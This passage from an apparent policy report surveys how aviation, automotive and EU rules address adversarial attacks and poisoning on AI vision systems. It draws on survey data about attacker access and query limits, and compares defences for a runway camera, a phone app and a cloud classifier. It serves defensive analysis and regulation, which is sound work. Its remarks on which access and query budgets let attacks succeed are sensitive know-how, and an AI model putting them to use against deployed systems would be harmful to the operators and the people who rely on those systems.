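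Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation. In these systems, the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. The consultation closed on 12 August. A camera that steered an aircraft without a pilot's supervision would come under the proposed issue.

### Binding rules and voluntary standards

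Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider must take measures against adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on confidentiality "where appropriate". *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) calls that phrase crucial because not every attack is possible on every system. For example, a provider might argue that a model needs less protection against inference-only attacks if nobody outside the company can query it.

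An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties, as the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already need safety approval. A draft standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), contains cybersecurity specifications for AI systems and may give providers a more concrete way to comply.

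Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the Act requires the EU to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules for them. For aviation, this duty comes from Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. In response, EASA published proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal isn't binding yet, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The industry standard ED-324 is also unfinished, with a target date of December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

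The aviation security rules already in force are more general. Two EU regulations known as Part-IS require organisations such as airlines, maintenance companies and air navigation services to have a system for managing information security, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*. EASA gives their starting dates as 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. EASA has also amended its certification specifications for large aircraft and helicopters to cover security threats, including "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. Altering data on a camera cable is an electronic interaction of this kind, but painting a pattern on a runway is not. Valentin's table of prevention strategies lists no restriction against the painted pattern if the attacker can also query a copy of the model.

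UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for road vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. Its list of threats includes replacing a sensor and manipulating the information a sensor collects. Manufacturers must test whether their security measures work, and they can use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard for cybersecurity engineering, to help comply. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, covers AI safety in vehicles, but it deals with errors and hardware faults rather than deliberate attacks.

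NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary too. It defines the attacks and describes known defences and their limits, but sets no requirements.

| Document | Binding? | Names adversarial examples? | Access control or robustness testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | no | yes, as "evasion" | testing; access control is optional |
| Part-IS | yes | no | security management, which can include access control |
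| AI Act, Article 15 | yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | yes | resilience to attack; the provider chooses the measures |
| NIST taxonomy | no | yes | describes defences but requires none |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | yes, where countries apply it | no | both access control and security testing |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | no | no | both, depending on the risks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | no | not its subject | testing for errors rather than attacks |

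The two binding rules already in force, Part-IS and Regulation No. 155, don't mention adversarial examples. Of the three documents that do, two are voluntary and the third, Article 15, doesn't apply yet.

### How much robustness to require

None of the documents in the table requires a formal robustness proof, so they are consistent with Valentin on that point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which concluded that no single method is enough for certification at every level of risk. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's design each met only some of the objectives.

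EASA judges each product separately, which avoids Valentin's problem of setting one level of robustness for every system. The applicant adds measures until the remaining risk is acceptable under the specifications for that product. For the runway model, the largest tolerable error might depend on the runway's width and on how soon other instruments would reveal the error.

Aviation usually expresses acceptable risk as a probability, which doesn't suit attacks. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which engineers commonly take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. An attack has no comparable rate, because the attacker chooses when to carry it out and can repeat it if it works.

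A certifier also doesn't know how many queries a real attacker will make. Testers can avoid guessing by using white-box attacks, which don't depend on a query budget, but they still have to decide how much the attacker may change the scene. If the model fails, the developer could argue that real attackers would do worse without access to its parameters, but would need measurements to support this.

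The certifier needs access that the developer denies to attackers. In its September paper, EASA advises authorities to work out what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review directly. It also suggests asking how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the data. A developer can protect data from tampering, which matters for preventing poisoning, without keeping it secret. For example, it could publish a dataset and still detect any later change to its own copy.

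### What practitioners say attackers can reach

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. About three quarters of them (201) answered every question. The table shows how many said that third parties had access to each part of their system:

| Part of the system | Third parties have access | No access |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
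| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The remaining participants gave another answer or did not answer. Most companies therefore already restricted the access that Valentin would restrict, but far fewer restricted inference. Third parties had enough access for a white-box attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.

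These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could reach. The questionnaire grouped clients with employees as insiders and covered third parties separately. Someone who buys a product to practise on it is a client, so the third-party figures may leave out Valentin's attacker. Practitioners could also report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be greater.

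The survey also asked how many queries a third party could submit:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Most participants who allowed queries set either a very low limit or none. Grosse and colleagues compared these limits with 11 published black-box attacks and found that only two needed fewer than 100 queries, so a limit of 100 would have stopped most of them in 2023. Such a limit would be less effective now, since the newest label-only attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 66% of images within 100 queries. Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because a company can easily change them. A certifier who accepted a limit as a defence would have to make sure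 nobody raised it later.

Results for photographs may not apply to most of these systems. More than half the participants worked with inputs of at most 1,000 values, compared with 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Even a hidden model or dataset may have public origins. Almost half the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker may be able to obtain the same starting model. Among participants whose training data were inaccessible, 47.1% took none of it from public sources, but at least 42% took some, and 10% took more than three quarters. An attacker who identified those sources could collect much of the same data.

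Companies that restricted access may have done so for reasons other than security. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between participants' knowledge of AI security and the access their systems allowed. They suggest that the business model, application or industry matters more, and conclude that regulation is needed. This evidence is limited because they tested 56 relationships and therefore used a strict threshold for significance. The weakest correlations that passed it were about 0.23 in size, so the study could have missed a smaller effect of security knowledge.

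The sample also represents aviation poorly. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online AI communities, and many worked in Europe or North America. About 9% worked in the car industry or for its suppliers, and the paper gives no separate figure for aviation. No newer survey appears to cover the same questions, so these figures, now three years old, are the best available.

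### Three systems compared

The restrictions protect different products to different degrees. The table compares a runway camera sold in many identical units, a phone app that runs its model on the phone, and an image classifier on the developer's own servers:

| System | Access the developer can deny | Access that remains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway camera | easy access to the parameters; direct input of pixel values; contact with the target aircraft's hardware | unlimited queries on a purchased unit; objects in the camera's view | manufacturer, airline and airport |
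| Phone app | easy access to the model file; confidence values | unlimited queries; the phone's camera; the parameters, with enough effort | developer, and users with older phones |
| Cloud classifier | the parameters; confidence values; large numbers of queries from one account | a few queries per account; more accounts; public surrogate models | honest customers and the developer |

In all three cases, the developer can also keep its training files private, but the attacker may find similar images elsewhere.

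The runway camera is the only one of the three for which physical restrictions help much. The manufacturer pays for the secure enclave and a separate key in each unit, the airline pays for inspections, and the airport pays for control of the runway. None of them can stop someone from practising an attack on a second-hand unit. Selling only to vetted airlines would make that harder, but the manufacturer would lose its other customers.

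The risk to a phone app depends largely on whether the phone's owner has a reason to attack it. Someone using an app to identify mushrooms wants the right answer, but someone trying to get past a bank's identity check may attack the app on their own phone, where they control the operating system, the camera and the number of queries. The bank could instead run the check on its servers, where it could hide the model and count the attempts, but customers would then have to upload pictures of their faces and would need an internet connection. If the bank kept the model on the phone and required a secure enclave, customers whose phones lacked a suitable one couldn't use the app.

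The cloud classifier gives its developer the most control, but the attacker can set each pixel exactly, without printing a pattern or showing it to a camera. The developer must therefore rely mainly on query limits, identity checks and stateful detection, which burden honest customers with delays, extra paperwork and false alarms. Article 15 doesn't require any of these measures unless the classifier has a high-risk use. A company that labels holiday photographs may reasonably decide that an occasional wrong label costs less than preventing it.
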